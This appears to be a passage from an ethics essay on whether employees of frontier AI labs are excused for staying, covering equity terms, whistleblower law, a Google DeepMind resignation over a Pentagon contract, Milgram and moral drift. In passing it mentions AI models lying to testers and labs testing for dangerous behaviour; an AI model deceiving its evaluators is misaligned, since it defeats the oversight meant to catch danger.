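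| Cost of resigning | Threat or forgone gain | How far it could excuse staying |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity, if the company takes it back | Threat, because she has already earned it | Mitigation, or perhaps duress if the loss would ruin her |
| Unvested equity | Forgone gain, because it pays for work she has not done | Not at all |
| Salary | Forgone gain, though a family may depend on it | Mitigation where the hardship would be serious |
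| The right to live in the country | A real loss, though usually the law imposes it and not the employer | Mitigation, and close to duress for someone who would be in danger at home |
| Status and friends | Mostly a forgone gain, unless colleagues deliberately shun people who leave | Slight mitigation |

For workers on visas, the risk of losing their immigration status is the most serious of these obstacles to leaving. In the United States, a worker on the common H-1B visa who leaves a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An engineer from a country at war, with children in an American school, might reasonably feel that she cannot resign immediately. But skilled AI engineers are in demand, so she could probably look for another sponsor before giving notice. Her visa situation excuses her for staying during the months this takes, but the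 excuse is weaker if she never starts looking.

High pay makes it harder to leave a job, but it also makes staying less excusable. Someone who would give up $5 million in unvested equity has a much stronger incentive to stay than someone who would give up $50,000. But if the person with $5 million at stake is already rich, she could leave without risking her home or her children's schooling. Her only defense for staying would be that the company offered her a great deal of money, and that hardly ever excuses wrongdoing, even though it often explains it.

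Friends can make it harder to leave a lab or harder to stay. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that helped create it. An employee whose friends mostly belong to that movement may lose some of them by staying.

### The cost of leaving since 2024

The clearest threat in the industry's recent history concerned vested equity. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on an agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to the passage Willison quotes on his blog, it barred them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

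OpenAI responded within days, telling reporters that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Quartz reported that the company would also drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the clause unless it had been mutual. However, the threat of losing equity could still have swayed staff who signed before May 2024, because they could not have known that the company would not carry it out.

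This threat could partly excuse a former employee for keeping quiet, but not a current one for staying, because it penalised people for refusing to sign, and somebody who signed could resign and keep her shares. It affected current staff indirectly, by giving colleagues who might have explained why they were leaving a strong reason to go at least as quietly as Burger's accomplice. The agreements thus kept the remaining staff from seeing the kind of open refusal that had made such a difference in Milgram's laboratory.

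In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies not to bar risk-related criticism or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits, and to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names.

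California has since met part of this demand. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

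The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who makes chips run faster would have to rely on more general laws. It also does not cover reports to newspapers. But a safety researcher in California who stays silent for fear of losing her job has a weaker excuse in 2026 than she had in 2024. The law does not reduce what employees lose by resigning, since it protects people who speak up and want to keep their jobs.

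Changes in equity terms have made leaving cheaper, at least for new staff. In April 2025 OpenAI cut new hires' wait before any equity vested from 12 months, the industry norm, to six. In December it told staff that it was abolishing the wait, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, a senior executive, presented the change as a way to encourage new employees to take risks. It also means that a new employee who is appalled by what she finds can leave in her third month and keep the equity she has earned.

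The largest change came in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. The company had let current and former staff sell shares before; *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) describes one such offer in February. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

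At that price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee owns. Fore estimates that the seven co-founders hold about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion in total. If the $232 billion includes their stakes, the other employees average about $17.5 million. At least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more, so the remaining 4,900 or so would average less than $11 million. Many recent hires must have far less, but some probably have enough never to need a salary again.

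Much of this wealth was still locked up. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $10 million in shares could have raised $1 million on the first day, before tax. Former employees could also sell on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

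The listing therefore removed most of the hardship that could have excused long-serving staff for staying, but it did not reduce the temptation to stay for unvested equity. Shareholders, including those who have left, also have a reason not to alarm investors. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. An employee who notices a problem in a model and has most of her savings in Anthropic stock faces the same test.

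Employees other than the co-founders also received a formal say, which Milgram's participants never had. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for them, Class E, with votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). An employee with such a vote shares some responsibility for how the company is run. She would presumably lose the vote if she left, which gives her a reason to stay only if she is prepared to use it.

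On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. Their choices over the next year or so will give some evidence of what has been keeping them. If many of those who think the work is too dangerous resign as they become able to sell their shares, money was probably keeping them. If they stay, something else must be keeping them, perhaps loyalty or a belief that they are doing good. A general exodus would be harder to interpret, since people with $10 million also retire because they would rather not work.

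### Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind

Alexander Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 over a military contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what an employee can do before leaving. He describes private conversations without quoting them and cautions that readers cannot verify these descriptions.

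Turner began his campaign in January, after US Department of Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's agencies. In February he emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied. Later that month the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner then set out to stop Google from accepting the terms Anthropic was refusing.

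He posted about it in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He noted who they were and approached them privately about a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Within a day or two it had about 250 signatures.

In March Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It would have required appropriate human control whenever a weapon used Google's AI to select and attack targets, and ruled out using the AI to profile people not already under investigation. It would also have had a seven-person body review defence contracts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment, and members of their teams told him not to expect an answer for months. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign such a deal.

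In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that some 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Within days, news came out that Google had signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use the company's AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) records that Turner resigned and that his departure was in the news by 15 July.

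Google defended the contract. In a statement that Turner reproduces, management called access to its commercial models on standard industry terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous, that Google needed to work with governments, and that it still required the benefits of any project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company's tone was defiant, and that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Someone convinced by Google's defence will think that Turner's colleagues did nothing wrong by staying and so need no excuse.

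Turner's story gives some idea of what colleagues who thought the contract wrong stood to lose by dissenting. He lost many evenings, part of a holiday and eventually his job. He describes unanswered messages and delays, but no threats or punishment. He was unemployed when he wrote the essay, partly by choice, since he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He adds that people who leave one top lab usually collect a large bonus by joining another. So his losses were mostly gains he passed up. A colleague in a similar position, without dependants or visa problems, could not have used duress as an excuse for staying.

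Employees were also more willing to sign a protest than to resign. Hundreds signed, but when Turner wrote his essay he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. That was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who told colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the contract. It also reported that Dean was leaving to found a start-up. Turner welcomed Dean's departure but noted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon.

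Some of those who signed and stayed may have failed at the last step, but signing commits a person to much less than resigning does. An employee can think a contract is wrong without thinking it wrong enough to justify leaving a job that consists mostly of other things. The signatories can no longer say, though, that they thought they were alone. Each knew that hundreds of colleagues shared the objection, whereas a participant in the baseline condition had no idea what other people would do in his place.

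To explain why large groups seldom turn shared objections into pressure, Turner imagined several senior researchers threatening to resign together and the company offering each of them a $15 million bonus to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and the threat would collapse. The company makes the researchers an offer and doesn't threaten them, so none of them has an excuse for accepting. But each can truthfully say that resigning alone would no longer stop the deal. Because a group threat could collapse this way, Turner put his hopes in Dean, whose departure he thought would hurt the company enough on its own.

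His campaign did not stop the contract. It may have had smaller effects. He quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials became warier of Google partly because its employees had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. An earlier staff protest at Google did succeed. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Several resigned, and Google abandoned the project. The 2026 protest had fewer signatures and less favourable conditions, because rival companies had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms and the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them. The two cases are too few and too different for an employee to work out what her own protest would achieve.

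One resignation also can't show how hard it would have been for anyone else to leave. People who resign on principle sometimes write essays about it, while those who wanted to leave but couldn't afford to mostly keep quiet, so published accounts probably make leaving look easier than it is. Turner objected to a particular contract, and its signing gave him an occasion to leave as clear as the learner's first demand for release. Many worried employees lack that advantage. An engineer who fears a catastrophe that may be years away might never get such an occasion unless she decides beforehand, as Mei did, what would make her leave.

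## What years in a job do to judgment

An employee can decide in advance what would make her leave, but the decision helps only if she still agrees with it when the time comes. Suppose Mei lists the events that would make her quit before her first day at the lab. Three years later one of them happens, and when she rereads the list she finds it naive. She may have learned something, or the job may have changed her. Milgram's participants hardly faced this problem, since an hour is too short to change much of what a person believes about hurting people.

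The length of employment gives employees their best argument for an excuse that the participants did not have. An hour in the laboratory can change what people do, but years in a job can also change what they believe, whom they know and who they take themselves to be. Many participants were distressed, which suggests that they saw the moral reasons for stopping and that the laboratory at most made it hard to act on them. An employee whose judgment has shifted over five years may no longer see those reasons.

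A defender can also use this argument when an employee is content and so seems to be under little pressure. The defender can say that she is content because the pressure has already worked. In her first year she lay awake worrying, but now she sees things the company's way and no longer feels any conflict.

### An hour, a career and a childhood

If years matter in this way, an hour-long experiment is poor evidence of their effect. In *Obedience in Perspective*, the psychologist Mastroianni makes this criticism of Milgram's work as an explanation of the Holocaust. Milgram said in 1979 that any medium-sized American town could supply enough staff for a system of death camps. Mastroianni asks why such atrocities are so rare outside the laboratory if a few minutes in the wrong situation are enough to make ordinary people take part. He also points to perpetrators who don't resemble Milgram's participants,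 such as the economists who planned the starvation of millions and the neighbours who looted the homes of people the Nazis had taken away.

Mastroianni thinks that genocide depends on generations of experience and on elaborate justifications that "cannot be created or overcome in a few hours or days". As evidence that history and culture matter, he notes that most Italian Jews survived German occupation while most Dutch Jews did not. The comparison is imperfect because Germany occupied the Netherlands for five years and Italy for less than two, but his wider point does not depend on it. Milgram never studied people who spend years persuading themselves and one another that something is right.

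This criticism weakens the Milgram excuse more than it helps employees. If an hour at the shock panel is a poor model of wrongdoing that builds up over years, the 65% figure is poor evidence about a career. The criticism leaves room for a different excuse, that a job slowly changes a person's judgment, but the changes Mastroianni has in mind begin in childhood and involve a whole society. An engineer who joins a lab at 28 grew up outside it and can still read the company's critics. Five years at a company is longer than the experiment and shorter than a childhood, and neither case shows how much that time can distort a person's judgment.

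### How a team comes to agree

Nine out of ten people on a team might think their company's plans are reasonably safe. Selection, socialization, self-interested reasoning and habituation could each help explain their agreement, but not all of these explanations provide an excuse.

*Selection* means that the company hired people who already held this view, or that few others applied. If so, the job didn't change their judgment, and their years in it can't excuse them. Mastroianni shows how easy it is to mistake selection for the effect of a situation. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and he had to stop after six days because guards had become abusive. Zimbardo later thought the same process had occurred at Abu Ghraib. Mastroianni objects that nobody had assigned those soldiers at random, and that people with histories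 of deviant and aggressive behaviour committed the most serious abuses. Random assignment lets a researcher rule out selection, but companies choose whom they hire.

People who join a group take on its beliefs and habits, a process called *socialization*. A new engineer learns how to do her job this way, but also which worries her colleagues consider serious and which they consider amateurish. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale lists conditions that make war crimes more likely: the authorities have approved a practice, the people who carry it out think their role requires obedience, the practice has a harmless-sounding name, someone else seems responsible for it, and the victims have been dehumanised. The last condition has no obvious counterpart at an AI company, but the others are common in large organisations. They could make it hard for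 someone to recognise an objection heard only from colleagues who don't take it seriously.

*Self-interested reasoning* does not require colleagues. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two co-authors gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When people learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. People apparently read the same facts differently once they had a stake in them. An employee who first studies the arguments about AI risk after accepting a job is like the people who knew their side before they read the file. This bias is a weak excuse for anyone who knows about it, as most educated people do, because she can ask someone without a stake to check her reasoning.

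*Habituation* weakens a person's reactions, although her beliefs may stay the same. An engineer is shocked the first time a model lies to a tester, but by the fortieth time she treats the report as routine. If asked, she would still say that a model that lies is dangerous. Mastroianni notes that perpetrators who testified after the war often seemed puzzled by the fuss, as if the events had been unremarkable at the time. Habituation isn't always a fault, since surgeons operate better once they are used to blood. It mitigates the engineer's blame somewhat, because shock might have made her stop and think, but she can still recognise the danger when she considers it.

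Of these processes, socialization best supports the argument that the job has taken away a person's ability to judge. Self-interested reasoning may support it where the bias is strong and hard to notice, but selection doesn't support it at all. The processes also reinforce one another, since someone with a large stake in a company has more reason to believe what her colleagues tell her.

### A lie in a lawsuit

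In *The Ethics of Wrongful Obedience* (2000), David Luban argues that Milgram's experiment corrupted the participants' judgment. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, so a participant who decided that the next shock was wrong would have had to admit that the last one was probably wrong too. People who want to think well of themselves would rather loosen their standards than admit this. Luban thinks the same gradual change can happen to lawyers in firms. A young litigator might begin with a slightly evasive answer to a request for documents and find each later evasion easier to accept.

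His main example comes from an antitrust suit that Berkey Photo brought against Kodak in the 1970s. Mahlon Perkins, a partner in the firm defending Kodak, told the other side that he had destroyed certain documents, and later swore to it, but he still had them. Joseph Fortenberry, the associate working for him, knew this and whispered a reminder, but Perkins ignored him and Fortenberry said nothing more. Perkins eventually confessed and went to prison for about a month. Another associate recalled that Fortenberry had known Perkins was lying but kept thinking there must be a reason.

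Fortenberry's whisper is a problem for Luban's account. He recognised the false statement at once and tried to correct it, so his judgment was working. He then failed to act on that judgment, much as a distressed participant in an obedience experiment might have done. The thought that there must be a reason may have come later, when he needed a way to live with his silence, in which case his judgment became corrupted only after he had failed to act.

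Luban could reply that years of deference explain why Fortenberry wondered about Perkins's reasons and did not treat the lie as a crime. That is possible, but we can't tell from one colleague's memory whether deference had distorted Fortenberry's judgment before he first stayed silent. If it had, the distortion might partly excuse that silence. If the distortion came later, it could excuse only what he did after that, and even then his own earlier failure helped produce the distortion. Likewise, an engineer who has stopped seeing a problem should ask whether she once saw it, and what she did then.

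### Soldiers and moral drift

John Doris and Dominic Murphy developed the idea that lasting pressure excuses people much further in *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib* (2007). Their argument about soldiers runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for an act only if they were normatively competent at the time, that is, able to see and act on moral reasons.
2. Combat impairs this competence on the spot, through exhaustion, noise and fear.
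3. Military life also impairs it from a distance. Training reduces soldiers' inhibitions about violence, makes them less independent in their judgments and often teaches them to see the enemy as inferior.
4. Together these pressures produce "moral drift", which leaves many soldiers unable to recognise or resist wrongdoing.
5. So we should presume that soldiers who commit war crimes have an excuse, usually a full one, even if they were not fighting at the time.

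Of the two claims about pressure, only Premise 3 could apply to an office. Brink divides the cases into hot combat (battle itself), warm combat (such as the killing of at least 400 unarmed people at My Lai) and cold combat (such as guarding prisoners at Abu Ghraib). A frontier lab is much colder than any of these, so an employee who used the argument would have to rely entirely on pressures that work from a distance, which Doris and Murphy call distal.

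Brink finds this part weak even for soldiers, because military training also teaches them to spare civilians and limit the force they use. Lab staff get mixed messages too. Their own leaders tell them that AI could be extremely dangerous, and some staff test models for dangerous behaviour, but they also hear that the company is dealing with the problem. Brink also objects to the presumption in favour of excuse. In criminal law, a defendant who claims an excuse has to support it. By that standard, an employee would need evidence that her own judgment had suffered, not just statistics about her colleagues.

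Doris and Murphy accept that an excuse is harder to establish the further a crime is from the battlefield. They still extend the excuse to Abu Ghraib, but propose punishing the excused soldiers. Brink finds this proposal extraordinary, because a full excuse normally rules out both blame and punishment. The proposal makes their conclusion easier to live with in practice, but it doesn't show that the soldiers were unable to see what they were doing.

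In the University of Oxford lecture, Wolfendale grants that extreme fatigue or fear may excuse a soldier, because someone who can't think straight can't make complex moral judgments. She denies that a narrowed moral outlook excuses in the same way, because we would then have to excuse nearly everyone who sincerely believed they were doing right, including many senior Nazis. She points out that among soldiers with the same training, some seem to enjoy committing atrocities while others feel disgust or regret. In her view, training works through the beliefs and goals that people already have. One Brazilian torturer, who told the sociologist Martha Huggins that he was a conscientious professional, had made torture part of his idea of himself as a decent man.

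Tivane (2026), in *When Soldiers Are Victims, but Real Victims Are Forgotten*, adds that soldiers remain morally selective even in combat. Someone who refuses one kind of killing but accepts another can evidently still make moral distinctions. Frontier lab staff are selective too. Hundreds of Google employees signed a letter against classified military work while continuing to work for the company. This suggests that their moral judgment was sound, at least about weapons and surveillance. The letter is weaker evidence of how well they judge the work they are paid to do, because a person can see what is wrong with someone else's project and still miss much of what is wrong with her own.

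### Blame for a judgment that has changed

Talbert (2009) argues in *Situationism, normative competence, and responsibility for wartime behavior* that soldiers can be morally responsible even if the pressures of war have substantially impaired their moral capacities. So even if Doris and Murphy are right about what training does to soldiers, it does not follow that the soldiers are excused.

His later work with Wolfendale explains why by basing blame on the attitude an act expresses. If years of training have convinced a soldier that certain villagers' lives don't matter, that judgment is now his own, and he acts on it when he kills them. Wolfendale also argues that if a torturer's sincere belief excused him, his victim would have no reason to resent him, and her standing would depend on what he thought of her.

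Woodside is not convinced by the appeal to victims. He suggests that a wrongdoer might owe his victim compensation even if he was not to blame, so we can take the wrong seriously without settling whether he had an excuse. The appeal is also less persuasive to someone who already accepts the fair opportunity account, on which a soldier who could not have seen the reasons against an act has an excuse even if his attitude was terrible. Talbert's reply therefore starts from a different idea of blame more than it refutes Doris and Murphy.

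It does point to a distinction that matters on both accounts. Talbert and Wolfendale allow a "justification-based" excuse. According to Woodside, a soldier might have one if he tortured a prisoner because he believed, through no fault of his own, that only torture could stop a serious threat to his country. A soldier who tortured a prisoner because he thought she deserved it would not. Woodside doubts that the two cases are so different, since the first soldier may also be giving his victim too little weight. But the distinction is easier to apply to a job at a frontier lab, where many disagreements are about what will happen.

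Two engineers might both think, when they join, that a 5% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Five years later, one believes the risk is only 0.01%, while the other still thinks it is 5% but no longer minds. If the first engineer's estimate is wrong through no fault of her own, she has a good excuse on either account. The second engineer has changed her attitude to the people at risk. Talbert would blame her for that change, and on the fair opportunity account she could claim mitigation at most, because she can still see the reason that used to move her.

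The first engineer can lose her excuse if she lowered her estimate because her pay depended on doing so. Talbert and Wolfendale discuss a far worse case of such *motivated irrationality*, in which Nazis' existing contempt for Jews led them to believe that Jews threatened Germany. Woodside agrees that a belief formed in this way doesn't excuse. An engineer who lowers her estimate to keep her job feels no contempt for anyone, but she too bases her belief on a motive instead of evidence.

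### Recruits who had warning

Doris and Murphy's argument applies poorly to frontier labs, even if it succeeds for soldiers. Armies take in many people straight from school and encourage them to think of themselves as members of a unit before anything else. They can also punish people who disobey or leave. Frontier labs employ well-paid adults, many of whom have other offers, and let them go home in the evening. Lab recruits have also heard warnings that the job might change their minds, whereas few soldiers hear such warnings about their training.

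Critics in online debates about AI careers tell engineers that they will be "assimilated". They argue that a frontier lab mainly produces more capable models, so it favours safety research that helps it release them and resists research that suggests it should stop. A newcomer who wants to change this has limited influence and must use it sparingly to keep her position. After a few years of choosing projects that the company will support, she may come to think those are the projects that matter.

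Others worry that staff will be "frogboiled", after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. They suspect that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their beliefs, and overestimate how much they will influence their colleagues. In a closed group, the total influence people exert on each other equals the total they receive, so they can't all influence others more than others influence them, even if almost all of them expect to.

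Others in these debates think the advice never to join a lab is overstated and could do harm, and some evidence supports them. Many safety-minded people left OpenAI, which we would not expect if the company had assimilated them. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. Even some critics who tell people not to join value the labs' published research on misbehaving models. The arithmetic about influence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show who influences whom. A few sceptical newcomers could in principle change many colleagues' minds.

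These examples show that assimilation isn't inevitable, but not how common it is. People who resign in protest or criticise their employer attract attention, whereas someone who has gradually stopped worrying has no particular reason to announce it and may not have noticed the change.

Warnings may not change many people's behaviour, as the Utrecht experiments showed, but this one affects blame even if it is exaggerated. A recruit who takes it seriously can take precautions like those suggested by participants in the same debates, such as saving most of her salary, keeping close friends outside the company, and telling them what would make her reconsider. If the job distorts her judgment anyway, she has a much better excuse than a recruit who ignored the warning, whose blame we can partly trace back to that choice.

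### The gap between staff and the public

A gap in belief between a lab's staff and everyone else would not by itself show that the job had changed anyone. This would hold even if a survey found that 90% of a frontier lab's staff, but only 40% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and even if the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

Selection could produce the entire difference of 50 percentage points. The odds of expecting such a discovery are 90 to 10, or 9, among the staff and 40 to 60, or 2/3, among US adults. If nobody changed their mind after joining, believers would have to be 13.5 times as likely as other adults to end up on the staff (9 ÷ 2/3). That is quite plausible, because a lab employs a tiny fraction of the population and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply.

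Departures could also widen the gap, but they probably couldn't explain all of it. If 40% of 1,000 recruits had been believers and all 400 had stayed, about 556 of the 600 others would have had to leave for believers to make up 90% of those who remained.

Staff might also be better informed. When Anthropic surveyed its employees, they reported using its model Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. People who use a tool all day, and sometimes see new versions before the public does, may be better at judging where it is going. But these figures are employees' own estimates, and people enthusiastic about a product may overestimate how much it helps them. If staff and outsiders agreed about what AI can do today, that would suggest the gap between them wasn't simply due to staff knowing more about present capabilities, but staff might still know more about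 how fast AI is improving.

A question about harm would also matter more to an excuse than one about discoveries. An engineer who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 may fear it more than someone who expects none. To learn whether a job distorts moral judgment, we would need to ask staff how likely their work is to contribute to serious harm and what level of risk would be acceptable. Even then, a gap between staff and the public would not show which group was mistaken.

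Repeating a survey would help only if it followed the same people. Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for its Public Record, a survey of the general public, and plans to repeat it regularly. Polls like this can show whether average opinion has moved, but not whether a particular engineer changed her mind after taking a job or took it because she already agreed with the company.

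A *longitudinal* study, which questions the same people over time, could do much better. Researchers would question candidates before their interviews and then every year, including after they left the company. They would also follow candidates the company narrowly rejected, who should be fairly similar to those it narrowly accepted. The various explanations would predict different results in such a study.

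| Explanation | What researchers would see over time | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Recruits differ from other engineers before they join and change little afterwards | Narrowly rejected candidates hold much the same views |
| Socialization | Recruits move towards the views of their own team | Recruits in more sceptical teams become more sceptical |
| Self-interested reasoning | Recruits become more confident that the work is safe as their financial stake grows | Some of the change reverses after they sell their shares |
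| Habituation | Recruits' stated beliefs hold steady, but the same incident alarms them less | Their alarm partly returns after a long break |
| Better information | Recruits' forecasts become more accurate | Outsiders who see the same evidence change their minds too |

An outside organisation would have to run the study, because staff might not tell their employer what they really thought. The results would still be hard to interpret. Someone may sell her shares because she has already lost confidence in the company, and several of the processes could affect the same person at once.

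The study would also have to separate inability from unwillingness, a distinction that Brink accuses Doris and Murphy of missing. It could show staff a flawed argument that a model is safe and pay them for each flaw they find. If they found the flaws only when paid, they had been able to see them all along. The case for an excuse would be stronger if people who had found the flaws before joining could no longer find them after three years, even for money, while the rejected candidates still could.

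Mei can try a small version of this on herself. Her list records what she thought before the company paid her anything. If it now seems naive to her, she can look for something she has learned since then that would have changed her mind when she wrote it. If she finds only that she has grown used to the work, she has good reason to trust the list.

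## Which excuses remain for frontier lab employees

If Mei trusts her list and resigns, nobody will ask her to excuse staying. Her colleagues who remain need an excuse only if the work is wrong, and many of them deny that it is. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin complains that dozens of people build more capable models at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with that company at the frontier, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are mistaken, but they are not asking to be excused, and anyone who offers them an excuse has already decided that the work is wrong.

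If the work is wrong, an employee who took part in it could say roughly six things in her defense.

| Plea | What she would have to show | What usually counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| "I was overwhelmed in the moment" | She had to act before she could think or ask anyone, and she went back to the matter as soon as she could | The rush lasts a night or a week, and the job lasts years |
| "I was under threat" | Refusing would have cost her something she already had or was entitled to, and she had no safer way out | Most of what she would lose is future pay |
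| "I didn't know" | She lacked a particular fact, although she had asked what someone in her post ought to ask | Company leaders have announced the general danger |
| "The job corrupted my judgment" | She can no longer see reasons she once saw, even when she tries, and she had taken precautions | She can still find the flaws in a rival's plans |
| "Most people would have done the same" | Most people would have failed because doing right was hard | People also fail at easy things they don't care about |
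| "I stayed to reduce the harm" | Her own work does more good than harm, compared with what she could do elsewhere | She is judging a case in which she has a large stake |

The last plea is a justification. If it succeeds, the employee did nothing wrong and the other five pleas are irrelevant. Even if it fails, she may still have an excuse, because she may have had good reason to believe it.

Some of these defenses undermine each other. If an employee says that staying was right but also that the job had left her unable to judge such things, the second claim is a reason to distrust the first. She can consistently say instead that she thought staying was right and that, if she was wrong, anyone with her evidence could have made the same mistake.

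### A failing most people share

The excuse that most people would have done the same is closest to the Milgram excuse. In 2025, Drake Thomas, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, defended a version of it when he objected to a commenter's implication that lab staff were evil. The comment appeared below Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which urges people to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is.

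Thomas placed most lab employees between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best. He argued that taking the job usually doesn't violate their principles, because they don't believe it does the harm that critics expect. He would rather blame people for particular acts, such as going back on a commitment or misstating their beliefs to please someone. He does his own work because he thinks it lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe on balance, but he sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful.

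One person replied that ignorance of the consequences doesn't remove responsibility for them. They argued that someone who works hard to elect a politician who then causes thousands of deaths bears some responsibility and ought to help repair the damage. Thomas accepted much of this, and said that critics could reasonably accuse lab staff of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, which might be the main moral failing of many staff.

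Another critic accused Thomas of special pleading for saying that working at a lab takes less of a failure of character than working for a tobacco company. The critic answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligent AI could kill about 8 billion, and that tobacco workers look worse only because their industry has carried a stigma for decades. The critic added that lab staff could not say they were just feeding their families and knew nothing, since most of them had heard the arguments and their own chief executives had acknowledged the risk.

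Thomas agreed that a typical lab job has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that failing to engage seriously with the arguments reflects badly on someone's character. But he thought most people would fail in the same way by default, so the failure isn't a sign of unusually bad morals. His opponents replied that most people don't fail in this way, because they never take jobs with anything like this much power over others. They argued that anyone clever enough to find a way to such power, and keen enough to pursue it, has a duty to use it well.

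The critics had good evidence for their claims about the warnings. In September 2026 Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Newport also quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, who wrote that more senior staff are generally more concerned. Marks cited no survey, but if he is right, ignorance is least plausible as an excuse for senior staff, who have the most influence.

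Part of the disagreement on the main point arose because Thomas was describing what most people would do if they had the job, while his critics were describing what most people have done. Suppose 80 people in 100 would ignore the arguments if a lab hired them, and a lab hires one of the 80. She is no worse a person than the other 79, as Thomas says, but she is also the only one of them whose carelessness has put anyone at risk, as his critics say. Whether that makes her more to blame than the others is the same question Holly Smith's example raises about two doctors who both failed to read the journal, only one of whom went on to treat a baby. Neither answer reduces her own blame, because the other 79 might have the same fault.

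The fact that a failure is common can reduce blame if it is a sign of difficulty. When most people fail at something they are trying to do, it is probably hard, and on the fair opportunity account difficulty mitigates. But most air passengers also ignore the safety demonstration, which is not hard to watch. To use this excuse, an employee would have to show that her failure to engage with the arguments against her work was more like the participants' failure to stop than the passengers' inattention. One test would be to offer staff $1,000 for a fair summary of the best case against their work. If nearly all of them could write one within a few days, they were able to engage with the arguments all along.

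Employees might find it much harder to take the summary seriously on Monday, when their salary depends on its being wrong. That difficulty is real and should reduce their blame somewhat. But the excuse is then the conflict of interest, and the number of people who would give in to it is only evidence of how strong it is.

A common failing can also be worse in some people than in others. A passenger who doesn't know where the emergency exits are is a little careless, but a flight attendant who doesn't know is failing at her job. This is why the critics' remark about power is correct. Most people's indifference to arguments about AI risk endangers almost nobody, so they have far less reason to overcome it than someone who trains the models.

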